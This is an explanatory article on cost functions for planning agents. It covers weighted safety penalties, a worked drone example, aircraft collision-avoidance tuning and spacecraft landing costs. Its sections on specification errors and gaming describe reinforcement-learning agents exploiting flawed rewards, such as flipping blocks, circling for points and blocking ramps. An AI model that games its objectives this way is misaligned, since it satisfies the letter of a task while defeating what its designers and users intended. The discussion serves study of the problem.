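# Cost functions for planning agents and the problem of specifying safety and ethical penalties

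## What a planning agent's cost function contains

A planning agent is a machine or computer program that decides what to do by predicting the results of its possible actions. Robot arms, spacecraft computers and self-driving car software can all work this way. The part of the agent that makes the decision, called the planner, compares possible trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one drive or one flight. The planner uses a cost function, a rule that gives each trajectory a single number, and picks the trajectory with the lowest number.

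A planning agent's cost function usually adds up several terms, including distance from the goal, fuel use, and penalties for danger or wrongdoing. When engineers choose how much each term counts, they also decide how much danger the agent will accept to arrive sooner, whether or not they think of it that way.

### The planning loop

A planning agent proposes actions, predicts their results, scores the predictions and acts. *WB-RSI* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that goes through all four steps. Its software assembles a small set of candidate movements from basic moves and variations on movements that worked before. It discards any candidate that would breach the limits of the robot's workspace or that matches a recorded failure. A world model then predicts the camera images that each remaining movement would produce. A scoring program rates those images for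 progress, for instance by how high the robot has lifted an object. The robot carries out the best-rated movement and uses its sensors to check whether it worked.

Many planners execute only the first part of a plan, then plan again from what they now observe. The survey *Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes model-predictive control in robots this way. The planner in *WestWorld* (2026), a study of simulated walking robots and other machines, adds up a cost over every step of each predicted trajectory, averages the sampled action sequences with more weight on those with lower total cost, executes the first action and starts over. Frequent replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction, because the next observation corrects it, but it helps much less with a bad cost function, because the planner uses the same function to score the next plan.

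A cost function can be very simple. In *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the planner receives an image of the goal, and the cost of a plan is the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal state, both in the model's internal numerical code for images. *LaLa-World* introduces the method with the example of putting a cup on a table while avoiding nearby objects, but the formula has no term for those objects. Knocking over a glass on the way raises the cost only if it makes the predicted final state differ from the goal.

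### The general form

Most cost functions outside the laboratory need more than a distance. Their general form is a weighted sum:

J = (w₁ × shortfall from the goal) + (w₂ × resources used) + (w₃ × danger) + (w₄ × wrongdoing)

The total cost of a trajectory, J, is a sum of terms, each multiplied by a weight, w. A penalty is a term that adds cost when something unwanted happens or becomes likely. When the outcome is uncertain, the planner uses the expected cost, which it calculates by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

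*BAP-SRL* (2026), a study of automated vehicles at intersections, uses a cost function of this type, which weighs efficiency, safety and how closely the car keeps to its path. The function penalizes collisions. It also penalizes entering a dangerous state before any collision occurs, using a probability that rises steeply as the predicted time to impact approaches zero. An ethical term has the same mathematical form as the others. It might penalize filming people in their gardens, or shifting danger from passengers to pedestrians. It is ethical because of the designer's reason for including it, which is not part of the calculation.

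A weight means little without the others. If a designer multiplies every weight by ten, every trajectory's total cost rises tenfold, and the same trajectory still has the lowest cost. Shi and Knox (2026) explain in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that only the direction of the weight vector matters. With four terms, the designer therefore makes three decisions, each setting how much of one term is worth a given amount of another.

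Different fields have different names for the number a cost function produces. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize numerical feedback called reward. Decision theorists use the term utility. As Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a cost is a reward or utility with the sign reversed, so evidence about badly designed rewards also applies to badly designed costs.

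### A delivery drone

Suppose a delivery drone has three options. Route A, straight across town, takes 6 minutes and 90 watt-hours (Wh) of energy, with a probability of 0.00001 of injuring someone. Route B goes around, takes 9 minutes and 130 Wh, and has an injury probability of 0.000001. The drone can also stay home, which costs the operator 20 dollars in refunds and lost custom. The operator prices time at 0.50 dollars a minute and energy at 0.0002 dollars per Wh. With P for the injury penalty in dollars, the totals are:

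J(A) = 0.50 × 6 + 0.0002 × 90 + 0.00001 × P = 3.018 + 0.00001 × P

J(B) = 0.50 × 9 + 0.0002 × 130 + 0.000001 × P = 4.526 + 0.000001 × P

J(home) = 20

Routes A and B cost the same when 0.000009 × P equals 1.508, which gives a P of about 168,000 dollars. The drone takes route A if P is lower than that and route B if it is higher. Route B and staying home cost the same when 0.000001 × P equals 15.474, which gives a P of about 15.5 million dollars. Above that, the drone never flies.

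| Injury penalty (dollars) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of staying home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.02 | 4.63 | 20.00 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 13.02 | 5.53 | 20.00 | B |
| 14,200,000 | 145.02 | 18.73 | 20.00 | B |
| 20,000,000 | 203.02 | 24.53 | 20.00 | Home |

Over a million deliveries, route A would injure ten people on average and route B would injure one. Route B would cost about 1.5 million dollars more in time and energy, or 168,000 dollars for each of the nine injuries it prevents. Grounding the drone would prevent the remaining injury for a further 15.5 million dollars.

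Suppose the operator, on reflection, would choose route B. A penalty below 168,000 dollars is then too low, because the drone injures people to save three minutes, and a penalty above 15.5 million dollars is too high, because no parcel arrives. If vans deliver the parcels instead, they may also injure people, but this cost function omits those injuries. The highest acceptable penalty is about 92 times the lowest, so the operator needs only a roughly correct figure.

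Governments publish figures that could serve as a starting point. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value of a statistical life at 14.2 million dollars for the base year 2025. This value is used to convert small reductions in the risk of death into money. With that penalty the drone still flies route B, with 1.27 dollars to spare. The figure was 9.1 million for 2012 and rose by half a million in the latest year. If it keeps rising at that pace and the operator forgets to update the 20 dollars, the drone will stop flying in about three years, even though neither route has become more dangerous.

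An injury is usually not fatal. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025*, from the US truck and bus regulator FMCSA, prices lost quality of life as a fraction of the value of a statistical life, with the fraction set by the severity of the injury. If the typical drone injury came to less than about 1.2 per cent of that value, the penalty would drop below 168,000 dollars and the drone would take route A.

The other prices need the same scrutiny. At 0.50 dollars a minute and 0.0002 dollars per Wh, the planner would use up to 2,500 Wh to save one minute, enough for nearly 28 flights along route A. Each price looks sensible alone, but together they set a rate that nobody would choose on purpose.

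Suppose the cost function also includes an ethical term, a charge of 0.02 dollars for every garden the drone films. If route A crosses 80 gardens and route B crosses 5, this adds 1.60 dollars to the cost of route A and 0.10 dollars to the cost of route B. The drone now chooses B at any injury penalty above about 900 dollars, so an engineer who repeatedly saw it choose B would learn almost nothing about whether the injury penalty was right.

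### Hard and soft constraints

Some requirements do not work well as terms in a sum. A route that needs more energy than the battery holds is impossible, and saving time cannot make up for that. Designers handle such cases with a hard constraint, which rules out a trajectory whatever its other merits. The workspace limits of Zhang and colleagues' humanoid robot are hard constraints, and the software discards movements that violate them before it predicts or scores anything. An agent may break a soft constraint, but doing so adds to the trajectory's total cost, as with the drone's injury penalty.

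Hard constraints are often the safer choice for a drone still on the ground, but in flight they can leave the planner with no permitted action. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes this problem in industrial controllers. A disturbance or an inaccurate model can put the machine in a state where every action violates a constraint. The controller then issues no command, and a backup has to take over. Engineers therefore soften the constraint by adding a penalty for violations to the cost function, which guarantees that the controller always has a command to issue.

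With a large enough penalty, a soft constraint gives the same result as a hard one whenever the hard one can be met. The drone's threshold is 168,000 dollars, since any higher penalty has the same effect on the choice between A and B as a ban on A. But that threshold was calculated from two known routes. *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018) notes that engineers are unlikely to know the threshold beforehand and use large weights to be safe. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) describes the practical rule of choosing the largest weight that causes no numerical trouble. If the weight is too large, the penalty dominates the total so much that the computer can no longer register differences in the other terms.

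Weighted sums have another limit, which changing the weights doesn't fix. Suppose a third route, C, takes 8 minutes and 110 Wh with an injury probability of 0.000005. It is faster than B and safer than A, and a sensible person might prefer it, but no injury penalty makes it the cheapest. At a penalty of 168,000 dollars, A and B both cost about 4.69 dollars and C costs 4.86. At any other penalty, A or B is still cheaper than C. In lecture notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, de Weck and Willcox list this among the method's drawbacks, noting that a weighted sum misses some compromises that no other option beats on every count. A hard limit can select route C. If the operator forbids any injury probability above 0.000006 and drops the penalty, A is excluded and C, at 4.02 dollars, is cheaper than B, at 4.53. Designers can also cap the expected amount of harm, or rank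 their rules strictly, so that no gain on a lower rule makes up for a loss on a higher one.

### Five kinds of specification error

A specification error is a difference between what the cost function rates as best and what its designers want. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a substitute objective is faulty whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true one. By that test, drone penalties of 2 million and 5 million dollars are equally good, since both produce the same ranking of the three original options.

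The simplest case is a missing term. Poole and Mackworth, in *Foundations of Computational Agents*, discuss route planners that send each driver the quickest way. When a main road clogs, the planner diverts drivers through side streets until those clog too, and many residents suffer so that a few drivers can save a few minutes. The cost function has no term for the harm to residents, which has the same effect as giving that harm a weight of zero.

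A wrong weight is harder to spot than a missing term, because the cost function already includes everything that matters. *TherapyGym* (2026) reports an experiment in which developers trained therapy chatbots with four sizes of safety penalty. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 with no penalty and 0.13 with a penalty of 0.1. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often destabilised training. This was a problem with learning, unlike the case of the drone that never flies, but the developers still had to find a penalty large enough to reduce violations and small enough to keep training stable.

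A poor proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in badly for what the designer cares about. Shi and Knox give peak acceleration as a possible stand-in for collisions when a car is learning to drive. Peak acceleration is easy to measure and crashes produce it, but so does braking hard for a child. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated highway where the true aim included short commutes but the program was rewarded for high average speed. Smaller trained programs merged their cars into traffic, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp permanently because the many cars on the highway then never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, since the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

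A wrong prediction can make the planner choose badly even when every term and weight is right. The planner calculates cost from predicted outcomes, not real ones, so the number it minimises depends on the world model as well as the specification. Searching for the minimum makes the problem worse. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), planners that sample many action sequences can favour those whose benefits the model overestimates. If the drone compared a thousand routes, each with some error in its estimated danger, the chosen route would tend to be one whose danger the model had underestimated. *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (2026) describes an extreme case, the "ranking blocker", which is an infeasible plan that the model scores as lower in cost than every feasible one.

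The last kind is a setting different from the one in which the designers tuned the weights. Suppose the operator chose an injury penalty of 200,000 dollars because the drone then took route B, as intended. In the next town, the safe detour takes 12 minutes and 170 Wh, with everything else unchanged. The penalty would now have to exceed about 335,000 dollars for the drone to take the detour, so it flies the dangerous route. The penalty was too low all along, but this wasn't apparent from the drone's behavior in the first town.

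All five differ from a failure to optimise, in which the planner misses the lowest-cost trajectory because it tried too few candidates or stopped too early. More computing power helps with a failure to optimise but can make a specification error worse. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and varied the size of the trained programs by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, larger programs did worse on the true objective, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly at a certain size. Among the other four cases, setting the penalty for acceleration too low did no damage in the traffic simulation. An error in the cost function may stay harmless as long as the lowest-cost trajectory happens to be a good one.

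An engineer can tell the faults apart by comparing the cost of the trajectory the agent followed with the cost of a similar one the designers would have preferred. Knox and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for finding loopholes in rewards. If the preferred trajectory had a lower cost under the planner's own predictions, the search failed. If it had a higher cost under the predictions but a lower cost under the actual outcomes, the world model was wrong. If it had a higher cost under both, the fault lies in the terms, the weights or the proxies, and more search will not help.

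### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course went in circles hitting the same ones and never finished. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task description rather than the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. They count the simulator as part of that description, since agents have exploited its bugs as readily as loopholes in a reward. For example, one simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs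 together and slid along the ground. Knox and colleagues dislike the term "gaming" because it blames an agent that has correctly optimised a flawed objective.

The more general idea is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. First, choosing the highest score on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors, as with the drone with a thousand routes. Second, the relationship between proxy and goal may no longer hold in the conditions that produce extreme scores, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can measure. Third, intervening can break the causal link between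 proxy and goal. Fourth, other people may manipulate the measure for their own ends.

Goodhart was concerned with proxies for things that nobody can observe directly, so the popular version of his law overstates the case. A thermostat targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure, as the blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* points out. The harm a proxy does also depends on the size of its rare errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which very large gaps between proxy and goal occur often enough that pushing the proxy too far damages the goal.

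Designers therefore need to know whether a term in the cost function measures something they want for its own sake. Knox and colleagues use the cost of petrol as an example. Saving petrol is a real aim, if a minor one, rather than a proxy for another aim. A car that saves petrol might be slow to accelerate out of the way of a collision, but with the correct weight, the petrol term would have almost no effect on how often the car crashes.

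## Aircraft collision avoidance: setting the cost of an alert

Large airliners carry a computer that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks likely, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. For decades this has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its intended replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), minimises a cost function instead. Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and published an early set of costs. The cost of an alert was the hardest to set. If it is too low, pilots hear so many needless alerts that they stop trusting the system, and if it is too high, the system warns too rarely to prevent collisions.

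### From rules to a table

Congress required airliners to carry TCAS after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people. TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If they would soon come too close, it calculates how much separation a climb or a descent would give, assuming that the pilots react after five seconds. It normally picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough. Many other rules compensate for sensor errors and unpredictable pilots. By 2010, engineers no longer knew the justification for some of these rules (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, 2010).

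In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had ordered one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend too. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says TCAS could have prevented the collision by switching the second crew's order to a climb, but its rules did not allow that in the circumstances. Engineers later fixed this case, but such repairs are slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) notes that version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years, though it contained only a few changes. It also reports that more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts came during normal operations, about half of them when aircraft were passing each other with a planned vertical gap of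 500 feet.

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table that lists the expected cost of every possible instruction in every situation. Engineers change the system's behaviour by altering the costs or the model of how aircraft move, and a computer then recalculates the table.

### The model and the costs

The engineers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Kochenderfer (2011) describes a simple version for two aircraft meeting head-on. Its state has five parts: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they meet, and the current order to the pilot, including the seconds left before the pilot responds. Dividing these into discrete values gives 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23 combinations, or about 8.7 million states.

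Each second, the system can stay silent, order a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, strengthen an earlier order to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse it, or cancel it. The pilot starts to respond five seconds after a first order and three seconds after a later one. Until the pilot responds, the aircraft accelerates up or down at random. The intruder moves randomly throughout.

The system tries to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Kochenderfer used these costs:

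| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Reversing an order | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an order | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

Kochenderfer described the choice as "somewhat arbitrary", and these are research values rather than those of the finished product. Under them, an alert is worth giving if it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than about one percentage point. The last row is a small reward that encourages the system to end an alert once the danger has passed. If an order stays in force for 20 seconds, the system loses 0.002 in reward, which raises the threshold to 1.2 points.

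### Working backwards from the collision

The number of possible trajectories is far too large to check one by one. Dynamic programming avoids this by starting at the moment when the aircraft meet, where the cost of each state is known, and working back a second at a time. The rule for each step is:

Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Here Jₖ(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k seconds to go, C is the immediate cost of action a, and T is the probability that the action leads to state s′. Suppose silence leads with probability 0.1 to a state whose expected cost is 0.5, and otherwise to a state whose expected cost is 0. The expected cost of silence is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If a climb order costs 0.01 and cuts that probability to 0.02, its expected cost is 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the climb order is the better action. Kochenderfer's computer filled in the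 table for all 8.7 million states in less than a minute.

In flight, the system has only noisy measurements of where the aircraft are, so it keeps a list of possible states with a probability for each. It looks up the cost of each order in each state and chooses the order with the lowest average cost. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the aircraft are safely apart and a 40 per cent chance that they are not. If silence costs nothing in the safe state and 0.2 in the other, its average cost is 0.08. A climb order that costs 0.02 in both states is therefore better, although a system that planned only for the more likely state would stay silent.

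This averaging treats the uncertainty as if it would vanish a second later, so the system never orders a maneuver just to improve its measurements of the intruder. Kochenderfer and his co-workers accepted this simplification because climbing or descending hardly improves those measurements.

### When the system stays silent

The 2011 table contains no alerts for the last five seconds before the aircraft meet, even when they are at the same altitude. In the model, the pilot needs five seconds to respond, so an alert in that period adds 0.01 to the cost and leaves the probability of a collision unchanged. Multiplying the cost of a collision by a thousand would therefore not add any alerts in those seconds.

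The silence is a mistake only if the model of the pilot is wrong. Some pilots respond faster than the model assumes, and a late alert might save them. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when pilots depart from the assumed response. The engineers therefore gave ACAS X a range of possible pilot delays, each with its own probability, and the table then recommends alerts closer to the collision. In the terms of the previous section, they corrected a wrong prediction by improving the world model.

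The system also delays some alerts much earlier in an encounter, which surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and still far apart, random movement will soon put one above the other. An immediate order might send the pilot the wrong way, so waiting a few seconds has a lower expected cost.

In one simulated encounter, TCAS issued a climb advisory after 4 seconds and reversed it 10 seconds later, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart vertically. The table issued no alert until second 15, when the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for a climb. It then issued a descent advisory and later strengthened it, and the aircraft passed with a gap of 396 feet.

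### Why the total cost was not enough

Kochenderfer then simulated a million head-on encounters. There were 3 near mid-air collisions with the table and 169 with TCAS. The table also issued fewer alerts (about 690,000 compared with 994,000) and fewer reversals (9,569 compared with 197,315). The simulation favored the table because the aircraft moved exactly as the table's model assumed, and Kochenderfer presents the results as a stress test rather than an estimate of real performance.

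Under the cost function, excluding the small reward for not alerting, TCAS had a total cost of about 12,450 and the table about 7,840. TCAS's 166 additional near mid-air collisions account for only 166 points of the 4,610-point difference, and almost all the rest comes from alerts and reversals. The totals alone therefore barely reflect that TCAS was more than fifty times as likely to let aircraft nearly collide.

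The engineers therefore judged each table by separate measures of safety and disruption. Kochenderfer and colleagues noted in 2010 that designers may find it hard to say how many alerts are as bad as one collision. Designers can, however, say how safe the system must be. Kochenderfer varied the alert cost from 0 to 1, simulated 100,000 encounters at each setting and plotted safety against the number of alerts. A designer can use the curve to find the alert cost that meets the safety requirement with the fewest alerts.

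The alert cost did not have to be exact for a table to improve on TCAS. In a more realistic simulation based on nine months of radar data, a table with an alert cost of 0.01 allowed fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS while issuing about as many alerts. A table with an alert cost of 0.1 also allowed fewer collisions of this kind than TCAS, and it alerted much less often.

### Fifteen months of tuning

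Holland and colleagues describe how the team made this method acceptable to pilots and air traffic controllers. Over fifteen months they produced nine versions of the table. They tested each version on millions of encounters generated from US radar data, on a European model, on models of particular flight procedures, and on more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy US terminal areas. They also inspected hundreds of encounters by hand. When they found a shortcoming, they looked for the term in the cost function that caused it, changed that term or added a new one, and recalculated the table.

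The main measure of safety was the risk ratio, the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it. The ratio was 1.48 per cent for the final version and 3.60 per cent for TCAS. All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, so most of the work went into how the system alerted pilots.

| Measure | First version compared with TCAS | Last version compared with TCAS |
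|---|---|---|
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | About two-thirds fewer |
| Orders to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |

The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but ordered more disruptive climbs and descents. If every alert has the same cost, the cost function doesn't favor a gentle order over a drastic one, and the drastic one usually gives more separation. The team raised the general cost of alerting and added a term for the difference between the ordered vertical speed and the current one. For an aircraft in level flight, this term adds a large cost to an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and none to an order to remain level. Later versions replaced many climbs and descents with orders to level off or limit vertical speed.

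In one encounter, the first version reversed its order ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. At the 2011 costs, ten reversals would add up to 0.1, so the planner would accept them whenever they reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than ten percentage points. That calculation assumes that pilots obey each new order, but the third or fourth would probably confuse real pilots. The team raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further one infinite, which turned a soft constraint into a hard one. However, a second reversal could be the right choice if an intruder changes course twice.

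The published 2011 table assigns the same cost of 1 to near mid-air collisions that happen with or without the system and to those that happen only because the system intervened. The evaluators, however, gave more attention to those the system had caused, for which the risk ratio fell from 1.62 per cent with TCAS to 0.81 per cent.

Holland and colleagues put the fall in the overall alert rate at 59 per cent in the abstract and summary table, but at 50 per cent in the discussion of the last version. They do not explain the difference, but 59 fits better with the rest of their data. Alerts fell by 62 per cent for major airlines, 64 per cent for regional airlines and 52 per cent for business jets. If these groups cover nearly all the flights, the overall figure cannot be as low as 50.

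The final version did worse than TCAS on one measure, strengthening its orders 6 per cent more often. It started with the gentlest order that seemed safe and sometimes had to follow it with a stronger one, whereas TCAS more often began with a drastic order and relaxed it afterwards. The team had aimed to equal or beat TCAS on every measure but accepted this exception.

### Parallel runways

Costs that worked well for aircraft en route did badly near airports with parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that an early version of ACAS X gave 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS on parallel approaches. The model used to compute the table did not include such approaches. An aircraft a few thousand feet away that turns towards another is a threat en route, but near an airport it may be lining up with its own runway.

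Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, notes that 92.6 per cent of the TCAS orders recorded around San Francisco over one six-month period came during parallel approaches. Pilots often responded by switching off the climb and descend orders. The penalty for a needless alert therefore has to reflect both the momentary annoyance and the protection pilots lose when they stop heeding alerts.

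Smith tuned a separate table for these approaches. ACAS X had 46 adjustable parameters, and Smith selected eight for testing and kept the five with the largest effects. Each candidate setting went through 100,000 simulated encounters, which Smith built from recorded landings, and received a score to be made as small as possible:

score = 0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × rate of needless alerts

Testing every combination would have taken far too long. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015), a later work on the same system, reports that one evaluation took about 20 minutes on 512 computers. Smith instead used a surrogate model, a statistical approximation that predicts the score of an untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is. After 40 initial tests, the program repeatedly tested the setting with the greatest expected improvement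 and updated the model with the result. The best of the 120 settings tested was the 103rd.

That setting raised the alert cost by half. It also shrank the zone that the table treats as a collision to 278 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically, though Smith still counted near mid-air collisions by the usual 500 and 100 feet. The tuned cost function thus penalised a narrower event than the one used to judge the system, because doing so gave better results by the usual definition. When the vertical limit was cut too far, to zero, the system gave few needless alerts but failed to prevent between 29 and 54 per cent of the near mid-air collisions.

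| Result on simulated parallel approaches | Tuned ACAS X | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions (1,429 without either system) | 2 | 7 |
| Rate of needless alerts | 12.9% | 35.8% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 236 | 2,283 |

Smith had tuned ACAS X on these same encounters, which gave it an advantage, but it also outperformed TCAS on other sets.

The search still depended on the weights of 0.95 and 0.05, which count one percentage point of risk ratio as much as 19 points of needless alerts. Smith tried several pairs of weights and compared the results with a ranking made by hand. Lepird instead showed aviation experts pairs of designs, asked which they preferred and calculated weights from their answers. Both methods still required people to weigh safety against disruption, but they could do so by looking at results instead of guessing dozens of penalties inside the table.

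### Costs added in flight

In flight, the ACAS X computer combines the table with other parameters before it chooses an order. One reason to do this is to keep the table small. Kochenderfer suggests a large penalty for ordering a descent close to the ground. Building that penalty into the table would require the state to include height above the ground, and even ten height bands would increase the number of states from 8.7 million to 87 million. It is simpler to look up the usual costs and, if the aircraft is low, add a large amount to the cost of every descent before choosing the order with the lowest cost.

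Some information also becomes available only during the encounter. For instance, the other aircraft's computer may signal that it is about to order a climb. Adding a cost to climbing can then keep both aircraft from choosing the same direction.

However, the backward calculation did not include these costs, so the table does not account for them. Suppose a landing aircraft is at 1,100 feet and the system gives no orders below 1,000. According to the table, the best action may be to wait a few seconds for a clearer view of the intruder, because the calculation assumed that the system could still order a climb afterwards. But by then the aircraft is below 1,000 feet, so the system does not give the order.

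### Approval and adoption

The engineers had unusually favourable conditions for designing a cost function. An encounter lasts less than a minute, the system can issue only a few orders, and everyone agrees on the main outcome to avoid. The engineers also had recordings of real encounters to test against and TCAS as the standard to beat. The FAA funded the work and, as the regulator, could require evidence from simulations and flight tests.

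Certification was a new problem because engineers cannot read millions of expected costs as easily as they can read a rule. In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues expected regulators to need confidence in both the table and the method that produced it. They also doubted that a system that keeps learning from experience would suit a task that requires certification. The ACAS X table does not change in flight, so regulators can test the same table that the aircraft will carry.

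RTCA and EUROCAE, which write standards for aircraft electronics in the United States and Europe, published a standard for the airliner version in 2018 and one for the drone version, ACAS Xu, in 2020. The drone version's tables take up about 5 gigabytes, roughly twenty times as much as Kochenderfer's table from 2011. The standards allow manufacturers to seek approval for ACAS X equipment but do not require airlines to replace TCAS. The two systems can coordinate their orders, so an airliner with one can safely meet one with the other.

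## Spacecraft: fuel against the risk of a crash

The main drawback of an alert on an airliner is disruption. A spacecraft often has to use fuel to stay safe, and most spacecraft cannot be refueled. A lunar lander burns fuel to reach smoother ground, and a satellite burns it to avoid debris. The reward function for one simulated lander includes an explicit penalty for fuel use. Satellite operators set the tradeoff indirectly by choosing the collision probability above which they will move the satellite.

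### Choosing where to land on the Moon

Iiyama, Tomita and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Landing Site Selection*, trained a program to fly the last kilometre of a simulated descent. The lander starts with 50 kg of fuel. Every five seconds the program receives a new map of how safe each patch of ground looks, picks a target and adjusts the guidance settings. As the lander descends, the maps become more accurate but cover less ground. Switching to a better site takes fuel.

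With its sign reversed, the reward becomes this cost function:

J = (1 × share of fuel burned) + (10 × crash or empty tank) + (0.1 × touchdown speed) + (0.01 × distance from target) + (1 × ground)

Speed is in metres per second and distance in metres. "Ground" is +1 if the landing site is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. In the published formula, the fuel, speed and distance terms have plus signs, which would reward the lander for wasting fuel and landing hard. Iiyama and colleagues call all three terms penalties, and their best lander touched down gently, so the plus signs are probably a misprint.

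Landing on safe ground instead of unsafe ground is worth 2 points, and a full tank is worth 1. One kilogram of fuel is worth 0.02 points, the same as raising the probability of landing on safe ground by one percentage point. A planner that followed these weights exactly would accept a one percentage point higher risk of landing on a hazard to save a kilogram of fuel, although a one-way lander has little use for fuel after landing.

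Iiyama and colleagues say the weights are hard to set because they depend on training stability as well as the designer's priorities. They expected crashes, touchdown speed and unsafe ground to need large weights, since any of these could destroy the lander. But a weight that suits the mission may make the program hard to train, as happened with the therapy chatbots.

The study tested four methods on 1,000 landings each, in which at least 80 per cent of the ground around the first target was hazardous. The last column below applies the weights to the average results. It omits crashes and empty tanks because the study gives no separate figures for them.

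| Method | Safe landings | Fuel burned | Touchdown speed | Distance from target | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained program without memory | 94.8% | 69.9% | 0.64 m/s | 2.5 m | −0.11 |
| Trained program with memory | 88.3% | 63.7% | 1.52 m/s | 4.5 m | 0.07 |
| Trained choice of site, fixed guidance settings | 93.2% | 67.8% | 1.19 m/s | 3.8 m | −0.03 |
| Single change of target at 500 m | 89.7% | 68.9% | 0.56 m/s | 0.0 m | −0.05 |

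The program with memory used about 3 kg less fuel than the one without, but it landed on unsafe ground more than twice as often. Its total cost was also the worst of the four, so the weights do not explain the unsafe landings. Iiyama and colleagues suspect that training got stuck on a strategy of saving fuel, which would be a failure to optimise.

The last two rows do point to a problem with the weights. The single change of target has a lower cost than the fixed guidance settings because its touchdowns were softer and more accurate, even though 10.3 per cent of them were on unsafe ground, compared with 6.8 per cent for the fixed settings. Yet 1.19 metres per second is a slow walking pace, and missing the target by 4 metres matters mainly if the ground there is unsafe, which the cost function already counts.

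Iiyama and colleagues deliberately left out a common requirement, a minimum slope for the approach. Engineers usually make landers come in steeply to keep them clear of the terrain and give their sensors a good view. Iiyama and colleagues reasoned that a steep approach is only a means to a safe landing. Their simulator marks ground as unsafe when the lander's sensors view it at too shallow an angle, so a program that comes in too low finds fewer places to land and should learn to approach more steeply. The best program's minimum angle averaged 72 degrees, but this is weak evidence of learning because the method that changed target once, with no training, averaged 71.

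### When to move a satellite

Satellite operators call a close approach between two objects a conjunction. They usually learn of one about a week ahead, when they receive a predicted miss distance and an estimate of its error. They can't judge the risk from the distance alone, because a gap that is safe with precise tracking may be dangerous with poor tracking. Instead, they usually use the probability of collision, which *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) traces to work for the Space Shuttle in 1992.

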